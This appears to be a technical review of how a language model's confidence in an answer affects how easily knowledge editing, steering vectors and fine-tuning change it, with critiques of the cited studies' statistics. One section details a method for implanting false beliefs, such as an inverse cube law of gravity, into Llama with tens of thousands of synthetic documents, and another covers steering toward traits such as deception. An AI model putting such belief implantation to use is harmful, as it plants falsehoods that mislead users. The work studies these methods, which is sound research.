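Turning the hesitant answer into "Tuesday" takes a larger shift than turning the confident one into "Lyon". Researchers usually report the new answer's improbability, $-\log p_{\text{new}}$. This is the sum of its implausibility among the alternatives to the old answer and $-\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the old answer's probability. The second term is 6.9 when $p$ is 0.999, but only 0.05 when $p$ is 0.045. The new answer's improbability therefore reflects confidence in the old answer much more when that confidence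 is high.

### How ROME and MEMIT write a fact

Each layer of a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. ROME treats one matrix $W$ in a feed-forward block as a lookup table. Its input, the key, represents a subject such as France, and its output, the value, represents what the model recalls about it. An edit has three steps:

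1. Run several texts that mention the subject and average the matrix's input at the subject's last token. This gives the key $k$.
2. Use gradient descent to find a value $v^*$ that makes the model give the new answer with high probability. A penalty discourages other changes to what the model says about the subject.
3. Change the matrix so that it turns $k$ into $v^*$ while altering its output for other keys as little as possible:

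$$W' = W + \frac{(v^*-Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^\top}{k^\top C^{-1}k}$$

Here $C$ is the average of $kk^\top$ over keys from ordinary text. MEMIT solves a similar problem for many facts at once and spreads the changes over several layers.

The old answer's probability doesn't appear in step 3. It can affect step 2, where the search has to make the new answer more likely than the old one, but the search can continue until the new answer is likely. This helps explain why both methods succeed on almost every edit when the test uses the exact prompt.

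Other prompts may produce a somewhat different key $k'$, and the matrix then makes only a fraction $k^\top C^{-1}k'/k^\top C^{-1}k$ of the intended change. Suppose the margin moves in proportion to this fraction, which is only roughly true of real models. An edit that takes "Lyon" from 9.2 behind "Paris" to 4 ahead shifts the margin by 13.2. If a rephrased prompt gets 60 percent of that shift, the margin moves by 7.9 and "Paris" still leads by 1.3. If the new answer had started only 1.9 behind and also finished 4 ahead, 60 percent of the shift would have been enough. This could explain why Ma and colleagues found that edits to popular facts worked on the exact prompt but often failed on rephrasings. But an implausible new answer would cause the same failure, so the result doesn't show that confidence in the old answer was responsible.

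An edit's difficulty also depends on what it must leave unchanged. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification*, added a penalty to ROME that protected five unrelated entities. When the penalty's weight exceeded 0.05, the search failed to converge within 1,000 steps, compared with the suggested 25. The facts and their probabilities stayed the same, so difficulty, measured in steps, rose without any change in confidence.

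### The new answer's improbability

The most direct study of the question is Ge, Rudzicz and Zhu's *How Well Can Knowledge Edit Methods Edit Perplexing Knowledge?* (2024). They applied 2,000 edits from CounterFact to GPT-2 Large, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J (6 billion parameters), using ROME, MEMIT, single-layer fine-tuning, and LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights alone. For each edit, they recorded the new answer's negative log-probability before the edit, which they call "perplexingness", and after it, which they call "ineffectiveness".

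They also built a second dataset from 99 chains of categories, such as British Shorthair, cat and animal. Each chain gives one specific edit ("a British Shorthair is a kind of dog") and one abstract edit ("a cat is a kind of plant"). The table shows how the new answer's improbability before editing correlates with its improbability after editing.

| Dataset | Model | Fine-tuning | LoRA | ROME | MEMIT |
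|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | GPT-2 Large | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| CounterFact | GPT-2 XL | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| CounterFact | GPT-J | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Categories | GPT-2 Large | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| Categories | GPT-2 XL | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Categories | GPT-J | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.08 | −0.02 |

All 12 CounterFact correlations are statistically significant, but with 2,000 edits even a correlation of 0.05 would be. The starting improbability accounts for about 41 percent of the variation in the final improbability at the largest correlation, 0.64, and less than half a percent at the smallest.

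These correlations show that new answers that are improbable before an edit tend to be less probable after it, too. They don't show that such answers are harder to move, because the predictor and the outcome are both the new answer's probability, measured before and after the edit. A method that did nothing would produce a correlation of exactly 1, and so would one that raised every new answer's log-probability by the same amount. The high values for fine-tuning and LoRA on the category data may be partly due to these methods leaving the answers in their starting order. Testing whether improbable answers are harder to move would require comparing how far each answer moved, and Ge and colleagues report only the correlations.

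The same reasoning may also explain the near-zero results on GPT-J. If ROME and MEMIT kept optimizing until nearly every new answer was likely, the initial differences between those answers' probabilities would disappear. Ge and colleagues suggest instead that GPT-J may store knowledge about categories differently. They also found that GPT-J gave the new answers higher probabilities before editing than either GPT-2 model did. Whatever the reason, how well the new answer's improbability predicts the outcome varies by model and method.

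Probability also does not explain the difference between specific and abstract edits. The abstract edits were less probable on average in all three models, and MEMIT was significantly less effective on them in GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL, but fine-tuning and LoRA were not. The researchers used a one-sided test of whether specific edits worked better, and for these two methods the p-values in the GPT-2 models were between 0.958 and 0.989. Values that close to 1 mean that the difference ran the other way, so the abstract edits probably worked slightly better despite being less probable. Some other difference between the categories seems to have affected the result, and its effect depended on the method.

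### The missing figures for the old answer

Ge and colleagues write that the old answer's probability showed no significant correlation with editing. This is the closest thing to a direct test of the confidence view in knowledge editing, and it goes against that view. But they describe it only as an early effort, and they don't report the size of the correlation, the sample size, or which models and methods they tried. Readers therefore can't tell whether the relationship was close to zero or the test was too small to detect it.

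The models were also rarely confident about the old answers. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) reports that the old answers to 1,000 CounterFact facts had an average probability of 0.045 in GPT-2 XL, with a standard deviation of 0.11. Ma and colleagues found that GPT-2 XL completed CounterFact prompts with the old answer 18 percent of the time, and GPT-J 30 percent of the time. With so few confident answers in the sample, even a strong effect of confidence could go unnoticed.

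The old answer's probability was only about 0.045, so confidence in it barely lowered the new answer's probability, and the correlations in GPT-2 XL mostly reflect how plausible the new answer was in its own right. The study is decent evidence that the new answer's plausibility can matter, but it provides very little evidence on whether "Paris" is harder to replace at a probability of 0.999 than at 0.9.

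### Implanting false beliefs

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, studied a larger model that knew most of the facts they wanted to overwrite. They implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, and sorted them into four classes by plausibility:

| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
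| Events before it ends | Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle falsehoods | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious falsehoods | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

They compared three methods. The simplest was to put a persuasive system prompt before each conversation. The second was AlphaEdit, a relative of MEMIT designed to change only directions that other knowledge doesn't use. The third was synthetic document fine-tuning. For each false fact, a language model wrote a detailed description of a world in which it was true, then generated 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other documents set in that world. The researchers trained Llama on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. Including the web pages kept Llama from bringing up the false fact in unrelated conversations.

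A model can repeat a claim without using it anywhere else, so Slocum and colleagues measured what they call belief depth. Their tests fall into three groups:

- Generality: whether the model applies the fact in practical tasks, in reasoning about its consequences, and in rough numerical estimates. A model that believes cakes bake at 450°F should use that temperature when it writes code for a smart oven.
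- Robustness: whether the belief survives instructions to distrust recent training, a request to find errors in a text that assumes the fact, and a four-turn debate with another model.
- Internal representation: whether classifiers trained on the model's activations treat the false statement like a true one.

AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. Prompting worked on the generality tests, but the beliefs it produced often did not hold up when challenged. Beliefs produced by synthetic documents usually did, except for some of the egregious falsehoods. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to critique a text containing it. Whether such an edit succeeded depends on which test one counts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, also found that egregious falsehoods were vulnerable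 to challenge when given to a specially trained model in its prompt.

Less plausible falsehoods had a lower final success rate and also needed more training. Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. The false belief usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. By 10,000, the models generally accepted the subtle falsehoods and the events from before the cutoff when asked directly, but belief in the egregious falsehoods kept increasing with more documents. Variety also mattered for the egregious falsehoods. With the number of training steps fixed, repeating 2,000 documents instead of using 40,000 different ones reduced belief in one of them from 80 to 50 percent, but didn't reduce belief in the more plausible facts.

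### A score that combines both answers

Slocum and colleagues then tried to predict success from the original model. They gave it multiple-choice questions with one true and one false option, normalized the probabilities over the two, and averaged the log-probability of the false option. On most tests, this average accounted for about 60 percent of the variation between facts in the final level of belief ($r^2$ near 0.6). The model's ratings of each fact's plausibility from 1 to 10 predicted belief only weakly, so its output probabilities were again more informative than what it reported about itself.

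The result is the best evidence so far that a probability measured before an edit can predict how well the edit works. But it can't show which answer is responsible. If the false option has probability $p_{\text{new}}$ and the true one $p$, normalizing gives

$$q = \frac{p_{\text{new}}}{p_{\text{new}}+p}, \qquad \log\frac{q}{1-q} = \log p_{\text{new}} - \log p$$

The right-hand side is the margin with its sign reversed. A true answer at 0.9 and a false one at 0.009 give $q = 0.0099$, and so do a true answer at 0.1 and a false one at 0.001. The model puts most of its probability on the true answer in the first case, but on other answers in the second. Because the two normalized probabilities always sum to 1, a low score for the new answer means a high score for the old one, which makes the old answer look firmly held in both cases.

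The comparison between classes has the same problem. The inverse cube law is implausible, and it also contradicts one of the best-known facts in physics, which appears in many textbooks and underlies much other knowledge. The confidence view and the storage view therefore both predict that it would be hard to implant. A better comparison would keep the true fact the same and vary the falsehood, for example by trying to implant an inverse cube law in one model and an exponent of 2.01 in another.

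Some of the predictive power also comes from the level of belief before editing. The original model already tended to accept the false versions of events that happened after its cutoff, and the outcome was the final level of belief rather than the change. The sample is small, with only 24 facts. Treating the relationship as an ordinary correlation gives a rough 95 percent confidence interval for $r^2$ of about 0.3 to 0.8.

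### What remains after a successful edit

The usual score for an edit, described in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025), also depends on both answers. It checks only which answer is more probable, so an edit can pass by lowering the old answer's probability, raising the new one's, or both.

An edit's success also depends on the target probability for the new answer. *KLOD* (2026) introduces an editing method that lets the user set this target. Edits were unreliable with targets below 0.4, but most succeeded with targets above 0.5. That threshold makes sense because an answer with more than half of the probability must be the most likely one. When the target is high enough, success on the exact prompt is a poor measure of difficulty. On CounterFact, KLOD and the ordinary cross-entropy loss it replaces both succeeded on more than 99.6 percent of edits, but KLOD scored 44.8 out of 100 for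 leaving other facts unchanged, while cross-entropy scored 1.9.

Edited models also tend to be less sure of their new answers than their accuracy justifies. Hasegawa, Sakai and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models*, found that on tasks involving meaning, editing raised the probability of the answers less than it raised accuracy. Holmov and colleagues' measurements fit this pattern, but don't test it. After MEMIT edited GPT-2 XL, the new answer outranked the old one in about 93 percent of cases, but its average probability was 0.61. ROME's new answers averaged 0.87. Both averages are far above the 0.045 the model had given the old answers, so underconfidence here means low probability compared with the edited model's accuracy, not compared with the facts the model learned in training.

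The old answer usually keeps some probability too. In *CaseEdit*, a single AlphaEdit edit moved most of the probability to the new answer but left some on the old one and on three unrelated options. The new answer gradually lost probability over as many as 200 further edits to other facts, but not enough to undo the edit. The study measured these probabilities over only five answer letters, so they don't show how likely the model is to write the old answer unprompted.

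A change of context can sometimes bring the old answer back. Ma and colleagues took part of the subject's Wikipedia article, removed the old answer from it, and placed the text before the original prompt. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, ROME's success fell from 99.9 to 55.7 percent, and the old answer appeared in 26.3 percent of responses. MEMIT's success fell to 81.2 percent, with the old answer in 14.5 percent. The model can't have copied the old answer from the added text, because it had been removed.

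*Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) used more pointed prompts, putting a Wikipedia summary of the old answer, a repetition of it, or a question such as "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" before the edited prompt. AlphaEdit had succeeded on all of these edits in Llama 3 8B, but the Wikipedia summary made the model revert to the old answer in 72.5 percent of cases. The researchers kept only cases that showed the effect, so this figure doesn't estimate how often edits fail in general. The prompts also mention the old answer, which could raise its probability even if the edit had erased it from the model, so the results from Ma and colleagues are better evidence that the knowledge survived.

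Holmov and colleagues trained one mask that removes a fixed set of weights from the edited layer, then tested it on edits not used in training. In GPT-2 XL, removing 10 percent of the layer's weights put the old answer back ahead of the new one for 82 percent of ROME edits. For MEMIT, removing 4.5 percent of the weights in one edited layer did so for 74 percent. The mask mostly eliminated a surge of attention to the edited signal in later layers. Holmov and colleagues conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress old facts instead of overwriting them.

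This makes sense because the methods leave most of the network unchanged. It also complicates the idea of resistance, since an edit can overcome a very confident answer on one prompt without removing much of what produced it. The mask experiment doesn't show whether confident answers are easier to restore, because its reversal rate covers all facts together, and most of the old answers in GPT-2 XL had low probability before editing.

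Even if an edit removed a fact, the model could often work it out from other facts. *ThinkEval* (2025) gives the example of an edit that changes Harry Potter's school from Hogwarts to Ilvermorny. The model may still know that Ron Weasley was his schoolmate, that Ron belongs to Gryffindor, and that Gryffindor is part of Hogwarts. None of these facts depends on how confident the model was that Harry attended Hogwarts, so being able to recover the old answer from them supports the storage view.

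Repeated edits can leave a similar conflict. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) reports that editing the same facts again made many answers revert to what the model had learned in training. In the third round, the researchers applied the intended answer again, but models chose it less often than after the first round, regardless of the editing method. An edited fact can evidently be easier to displace than an original one, even when each is the model's top answer to the original prompt.

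### Subjects that resist updating

If a fact's subject area affects how easily a model learns a new version of it, a test of confidence has to account for that too. In *KnowledgeSmith*, Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026) edited 13 models with 1 billion to 123 billion parameters, using questions from biology, economics, history and physics. They used AlphaEdit for editing and ReLearn for unlearning, and trained on 1 to 10,000 examples. In their version of unlearning, the model had to learn a replacement fact, so both methods had a new target answer.

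History had the lowest accuracy after updating, and sometimes barely improved even with thousands of examples. Luo and colleagues also arranged each subject as a tree, with broad concepts at the root and specific facts at the leaves. They report a lower maximum accuracy for broad concepts, which they attribute to having to change everything that depends on them. This resembles the results for abstract categories under MEMIT and would support the storage view.

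The size of these effects is hard to judge, however. The questions had four options, so guessing would score 25 percent. Accuracy runs from about 22 to 32 percent in the plots that compare subjects, and from about 20 to 23.5 percent in the plot that compares levels of the tree. Many of the updates may not have worked at all, and small differences between groups could have other causes. Luo and colleagues also didn't record the models' confidence before the change. History facts might be harder to change because models are more certain of the dates and names, because the new answers are less plausible, or because of how models store such facts.

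### A regression that could separate them

Researchers could settle much of this by fitting one model to a large set of edits:

$$D = \beta_0 + \beta_1\log\frac{p}{1-p} + \beta_2\log\frac{1}{s} + \beta_3\log f + \text{method}$$

Here $D$ is the number of training steps until the new answer leads on rephrased prompts, and $f$ is how often the old fact occurred in training. The next two terms are the parts of the margin from the start of this section: the old answer's log-odds and the new answer's implausibility among the alternatives. Entering both raw probabilities instead would be a problem because a very confident old answer forces the new one to be improbable. The method term would give each editing method its own baseline and values of $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$.

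The important comparison is between $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$. If they are equal, only the distance between the two answers matters, and confidence in the old answer has no special role. If $\beta_1$ is larger, high-confidence answers are harder to edit than the distance alone would explain, as the confidence view predicts. If $\beta_1$ is near zero and $\beta_2$ is not, the remark by Ge and colleagues was right. On the objective view, $\beta_1$ should vary with the loss and be much larger for methods that rely on suppressing the old answer. On the storage view, both coefficients should shrink when researchers add a measure of entanglement or of the circuit behind each fact.

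Estimating $\beta_2$ should be fairly easy, because researchers choose the new answer. They could edit the same fact toward five different answers, from plausible to absurd, starting from a fresh copy of the model each time. This would hold frequency, storage and confidence in the old answer fixed. The same method doesn't work for $\beta_1$, because changing the confidence in the old answer means using a different fact or a different model. Estimating $\beta_1$ therefore still requires facts matched on training frequency, including many with a confidence above 0.99.

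## Whether confident behaviors resist steering vectors

Researchers usually compute a steering vector by averaging, without a training loss, so steering can help test whether the training objective creates the link between confidence and difficulty. If confident behaviors still take more steering than hesitant ones, a vanishing gradient can't be the reason. Researchers have mostly steered traits, such as flattery or a preference for quick rewards, and have rarely tried to change a fact.

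### Building and applying a vector

The most common method, contrastive activation addition, starts with pairs of texts that differ only in whether they show the behavior. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, gives an example about quick rewards. A question offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week, where "A" means waiting and "B" means taking the money. One copy of the text ends with the answer "B", which shows the behavior, and the other ends with "A". The model reads both copies, and researchers record the activation at the answer letter in a chosen layer. They then average the difference over many questions:

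$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[h(x_i, y_i^+) - h(x_i, y_i^-)\right]$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $x_i$ is a question, $y_i^+$ is the answer that shows the behavior and $y_i^-$ is the other answer. Researchers swap the letters in about half the questions to try to keep the vector from encoding just "answer B". To steer the model, they replace $h$ with $h + ms$ in the same layer while the model generates text. The multiplier $m$ sets the strength, and a negative value discourages the behavior.

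About 150 pairs were enough to give a stable steering direction for most of the 36 behaviors that Braun studied. The choice of layer matters more. Bigelow and colleagues found that one layer worked best in each model they steered (the twelfth of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B), and that steering at most other layers had no clear effect.

### A constant shift in log-odds

Suppose the log-odds of a behavior are a linear function of the activation, $w \cdot h + c$. Adding $ms$ to the activation raises them by $m\,(w \cdot s)$, whatever $h$ was. The vector then shifts every prompt by the same number of log-odds. Bigelow and colleagues start from this idea in their belief-dynamics model, which also treats examples in the prompt as evidence for the behavior:

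$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = am + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

The behavior has probability $p$, and $b$ is its log-odds without steering or examples. The effect of one unit of steering strength is $a$, the number of examples is $N$, and their weight is $\gamma$. When $\alpha$ is positive, each additional example has less effect.

Bigelow and colleagues tested five personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each persona's dataset has 1,000 questions asking whether the model would say a certain statement, and the answer that fits the persona is "Yes" for half of them and "No" for the rest. The researchers varied the steering strength and gave the model between 0 and 128 examples. For each setting, they averaged the probability of the persona's answer over 100 random prompts. They fitted the formula's four parameters separately for each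 model and persona. The formula's correlation of 0.98 is an average over the personas in Llama 3.1 8B, at steering strengths left out of the fit. The correlation was 0.97 or 0.98 in two other small models and in the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

Without examples, a behavior reaches even odds when $am = -b$. This takes a log-odds shift of 4.6 if the behavior starts at a probability of 0.01, and 0.85 if it starts at 0.3. If a unit of strength has the same effect in both cases, the first needs a vector 5.4 times as strong. The same applies to suppression, so lowering a behavior's probability from 0.99 to 0.5 also takes a shift of 4.6.

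Confident behaviors should therefore take more steering, even though steering involves no loss function. But the required shift grows slowly with confidence. A behavior at 0.999 needs a shift of 6.9, about 50% more than one at 0.99, whereas gradient ascent took about ten times as long in the earlier example with two answers. The number of prompt examples needed grows faster than the steering shift. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, a behavior that starts twice as far from even odds needs four times as many examples.

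Steering also has a maximum useful strength. In Llama 3.1 8B, the formula held for strengths between −3 and 3 for the first three personas, but only between −1.5 and 1.5 for the other two. With much stronger vectors, the probability drifted toward 0.5, as it would with random answers. A very confident behavior may therefore need a stronger vector than the model can be given before its answers become random. If $a$ is 1 and the limit is 3, a behavior that starts at a probability of 0.01 can only reach 0.17. A probability of 0.5 is also a poor threshold for success, because a vector that breaks the model can produce it too.

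### Strength within a behavior and differences between behaviors

The correlation of 0.98 measures how well the formula describes each behavior as strength and examples vary. It doesn't show that confident behaviors are harder to steer, because $a$ can differ for each behavior. The strength needed to reach even odds is $-b/a$. A behavior that starts at a probability of 0.01 with $a = 4$ would need a strength of 1.1, while one that starts at 0.3 with $a = 0.5$ would need 1.7. If $a$ varies this much between behaviors, starting confidence will predict difficulty poorly.

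The results for narcissism suggest that $a$ does vary. This persona responded less to weak steering than the other four did, and it needed more examples. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that the model had a weaker signal for this trait, which would be a difference in representation rather than in starting probability.

On a stronger version of the confidence view, $a$ is smaller for confident behaviors, so each unit of steering achieves less. The closest evidence comes from an appendix on traits the model already tends to express, including an interest in science, an interest in music and a desire to create allies. These traits remained steerable, and their response curves had roughly the same shape as those of the unlikely personas. The held-out correlation was lower, at 0.87, perhaps partly because probabilities near the maximum vary less and leave less to predict. This is some evidence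 that confident behaviors are not especially resistant to steering, but Bigelow and colleagues compared the shapes of the curves and did not test whether $a$ falls as starting confidence rises.

Fitting averages also hides how a behavior's probability varies across prompts. An average of 0.3 can mean that every prompt gives about 0.3, or that three prompts in ten give nearly 1 and the rest nearly 0. Adding 0.85 to the log-odds on every prompt raises the average to about 0.5 in the first case but barely changes it in the second.

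### Prompts that move the wrong way

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) found that the same steering vector can move different prompts in opposite directions. The paper scored each prompt by the log-odds between two answers, which is the logit of the answer that shows the behavior minus the logit of the other. It measured steerability as the slope of this score as the steering strength increased from −1.5 to 1.5. On several of the 40 datasets, almost half the prompts moved away from the intended behavior, so the vectors did not add the same amount to every prompt's log-odds.

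Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found the same problem in about a third of prompts across 36 datasets. The share ranged from 3 to 50 percent by dataset. They tried seven ways of writing the contrasting examples, and none was clearly better.

High starting confidence could explain why some prompts move less, but not why they would move backward. Tan and colleagues traced part of the variation to the answer format. Some behaviors were easier to steer when "A" was the answer that represented the behavior, and others when "B" was, even though the training examples used each letter equally often. They found a similar bias with "Yes" and "No".

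Tan and colleagues found that a dataset's steerability in Llama 2 7B correlated at 0.77 with its steerability in Qwen 1.5 14B, and concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. Confidence could still be a cause, since the two chat models may be similarly confident about the same behaviors. In another analysis, they built a vector under one prompt and applied it under another that encouraged or discouraged the behavior. The vector tended to work less well when the model's unsteered scores under the two prompts were further apart, with correlations of −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen. This shows how much a change of prompt matters, but doesn't test whether the model resists steering more when it is confident.

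Both teams could answer that question with existing data by testing whether prompts with more extreme scores before steering have flatter slopes. They needed those starting scores to calculate how far steering moved each prompt's score. Weak vectors would give the fairest test, because a vector strong enough to give every prompt the same final score would shift scores most on the prompts that were initially most opposed to the steered behavior, making confident behavior look easy to change.

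### Agreement and separation among activations

Braun and colleagues looked for an explanation in the activations that make up the vector. For each dataset, they measured the cosine similarity between the individual differences and their average. Where the differences pointed in similar directions, steering had larger effects and fewer prompts moved the wrong way. They also projected the activations onto the line through the two averages and measured how well the two groups separated:

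$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+-\mu_-|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{2}(\sigma_+^2+\sigma_-^2)}}$$

Here $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the average positions of the two groups on the line, and $\sigma_+^2$ and $\sigma_-^2$ are their variances. Better separation also predicted more successful steering.

Both results suggest that steering works when the model represents a behavior along one consistent direction, which supports the storage view. Neither measure depends directly on which answer the model would have chosen, because the researchers supplied both answers.

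However, part of the first result may follow from averaging the differences to get the steering vector. If all the differences have the same length, their average cosine similarity to the steering vector equals the vector's length divided by that shared length. Scattered differences therefore produce a shorter vector, which shifts the activations less at a fixed steering strength. This could explain smaller effects, but not prompts on which steering has the opposite of its intended effect.

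*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B toward a larger set of 50 behaviors and found almost no correlation (−0.045) between how far apart the positive and negative examples were and how strongly the steered model showed the trait. This differs from the earlier result on separation but doesn't necessarily conflict with it. Two groups of activations can have distant averages and still overlap if each is widely spread, which $d'$ takes into account and a simple difference does not. It is also unclear what Bas and Novak measured, because they describe separation once as a difference in activations and once as a difference in trait scores.

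### When the score looks like resistance

Scoring steering by the change in probability has the same flaw as scoring unlearning that way, and the flaw affects very unlikely behaviors as well as near-certain ones. The table shows the effect of a vector that adds 2 to the log-odds.

| Starting probability | After steering | Change in probability | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.006 | 2 |
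| 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.46 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.985 | 0.085 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.009 | 2 |

Measured by the change in probability, the behavior that starts at 0.3 looks about 75 times as steerable as the one that starts at 0.001. This is a floor effect, and it looks just like resistance to steering in a model that confidently avoids the behavior. There is also a ceiling effect, because a behavior that is already nearly certain has almost no room to increase.

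Tan and colleagues preferred logit differences to probabilities partly because logit differences are likely to respond more linearly to changes in the activations. They point out that both measures rank the model's tendencies in the same order. However, the two measures can rank changes in those tendencies differently. Increasing the logit difference by 3 from a probability of 0.001 adds only 0.02 to the probability, while increasing it by 1 from a probability of 0.3 adds 0.24.

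Logit differences compare only two answers, so a vector can widen the gap between "Yes" and "No" while making the model likely to write something else. A large change in the logit difference can also leave behavior almost the same, as when a probability rises from 0.001 to 0.007. Studies therefore need to report both the shift in log-odds and what the model writes.

### Predicting success with the logit lens

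The logit lens applies a language model's last step, which turns activations into logits, to the activations of an earlier layer. This shows which word the model would produce if it stopped there. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) used the lens to predict which concepts steering can control. Billa tested 24 concepts, each with two possible answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia", and found the layer where the lens most often ranked the correct word first for each concept. Across five models, the lens's accuracy at that layer correlated at 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest increase steering produced in the target word's probability.

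Billa acknowledges that some of this is a floor effect, because many concepts scored close to zero on both measures. Only 9 to 14 concepts per model had a lens accuracy above 0.1, and among these the correlation was about 0.5 in two of the models and 0.84 to 0.93 in the other three.

The target word's starting probability may explain part of what remains. In a separate set of tasks, the lens rarely found the correct word for prompts that the model got wrong. The target words of concepts with low lens accuracy therefore probably had low probability before steering, and measuring steering by the change in probability makes such concepts look hard to steer. Testing the lens against changes in log-odds would show how much of its success comes from using the probability scale.

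Billa recommends checking the starting probability, but his example is unconvincing. He attributes a weak result for "he" and "she" to a starting probability of about 0.4, which he says left little room for improvement. But a log-odds shift of 1 would raise 0.4 to 0.64, because a given shift changes probability most near 0.5. The size of the effect is also uncertain, since the paper gives it as 0.012 in one place and 0.151 in another.

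Billa's demonstration with London and Paris shows more clearly that the layer matters. He built a vector from prompts whose correct answer was one city or the other and added it to OLMo 2 1B, a small open model. The vector changed the completion of "The capital of England is" from "London" to "Paris" when he added it at the layer identified with the lens, but not at the middle layer, where researchers often steer by default. The model was probably confident about "London", though Billa doesn't report its probability. Its confidence before steering was the same in both tests, so confidence can't explain why steering worked at only one of the layers.

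### Traits and public figures

Bas and Novak also compared types of behavior. They compared steering a model toward a trait with telling the same model to adopt it, and had GPT-4.1 rate from 0 to 100 how strongly each response showed the trait.

| Type of behavior | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Harmful tendencies, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
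| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can strengthen dispositions a model already has, but can't supply the knowledge needed to imitate a particular person. This would be another reason why two behaviors that start with the same probability could differ in how hard they are to steer, depending on what each requires.

The scores are weaker evidence than they seem because they measure a trait's final level, not how much steering changed it. A chat model may already seem agreeable and conscientious, so some personality traits could score highly even if the vector had little effect. The ranking is also different elsewhere in the paper, where character types and formatting styles reach the highest scores and personality traits peak lower, although public figures still come last. Steering also badly reduced relevance to the question, which scored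 44.0 on average, compared with about 80 for prompted models.

### Predicting success from the first few tokens

In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tried to predict, before a model had finished its response, whether steering would succeed. They steered three small models toward 150 concepts, such as using emojis or answering like a lawyer, and collected 1.4 million responses to 50 prompts at many steering strengths. Another model labeled each response as successful, missing the concept, or incoherent. The range of strengths that worked varied widely between concepts and somewhat less between prompts.

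The classifier compares the model's activations with and without the vector over the first six tokens. It measures how closely the activations align with the vector, how far and in what direction they have moved, and how this changes from token to token. It also uses the vector's length and the steering strength. Its macro-F1, an accuracy score that gives the three labels equal weight, was about 0.7 for concepts that were not in its training data. When it used only the vector's length and the steering strength, it scored between 0.50 and 0.64. The direction the activations moved was more informative than the distance.

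The predictors didn't include output probability or entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability across possible outputs, so the results don't show whether confidence would improve the prediction. The classifier also uses activations recorded after steering has begun, so it partly detects an outcome already under way. A test of resistance would need predictors measured in the unsteered model.

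Fan and colleagues also excluded every prompt-concept pair for which the unsteered response already showed the concept. This keeps the classifier from being credited with successes that the vector did not cause, but it removes many of the behaviors that start out most probable. The remaining cases could still show whether unlikely behaviors are harder to induce. The method already runs the unsteered model on the same tokens for comparison, so adding that model's output probabilities would take almost no extra compute.

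## Whether confident behaviors survive fine-tuning

Unlike a steering vector, fine-tuning changes a model permanently, including in ways nobody intended. For example, a company that trains a chatbot on its product manuals still wants it to know the capital of France. Confidence could protect such knowledge from accidental damage without making it hard to remove on purpose, since training that targets an answer acts on it directly at every step. Accidental damage and deliberate removal therefore need separate evidence.

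### Margins and accidental forgetting

Su and Zhang tracked the margins of 64 facts at a time while they trained models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters on other material. Some of the facts were true ones from CounterFact, and the others were invented associations they had first taught the model. They trained with LoRA and plain gradient descent for 40 or 80 steps, checked the margins every ten steps, and counted a fact as forgotten if its margin was below zero at any check. They ran 112 conditions, which differed in model, facts, learning rate, random seed or length of training.

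For each condition, Su and Zhang made a trial run and recorded the lowest margin each fact reached. They classed a fact as safe if that margin was at least 0.67, meaning the right answer stayed nearly twice as likely as its strongest rival. They chose this threshold to fit the first 41 conditions, so only the 71 later ones test the rule independently, and it held in all of them. Across all conditions, models forgot a "safe" fact only 5 times in about 18,000 chances. But the rule covered just 12 percent of the eligible facts in the later conditions.

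This supports the claim that larger margins protect facts, but only over a narrow range. In the smallest model, the median margin was 0.71, while an answer of "Paris" with probability 0.999 has a margin of at least 6.9. The study therefore mostly compares low-confidence answers with one another. The rule also uses margins from a trial run of the same training, so it isn't a pure test of whether confidence before training predicts which facts survive.

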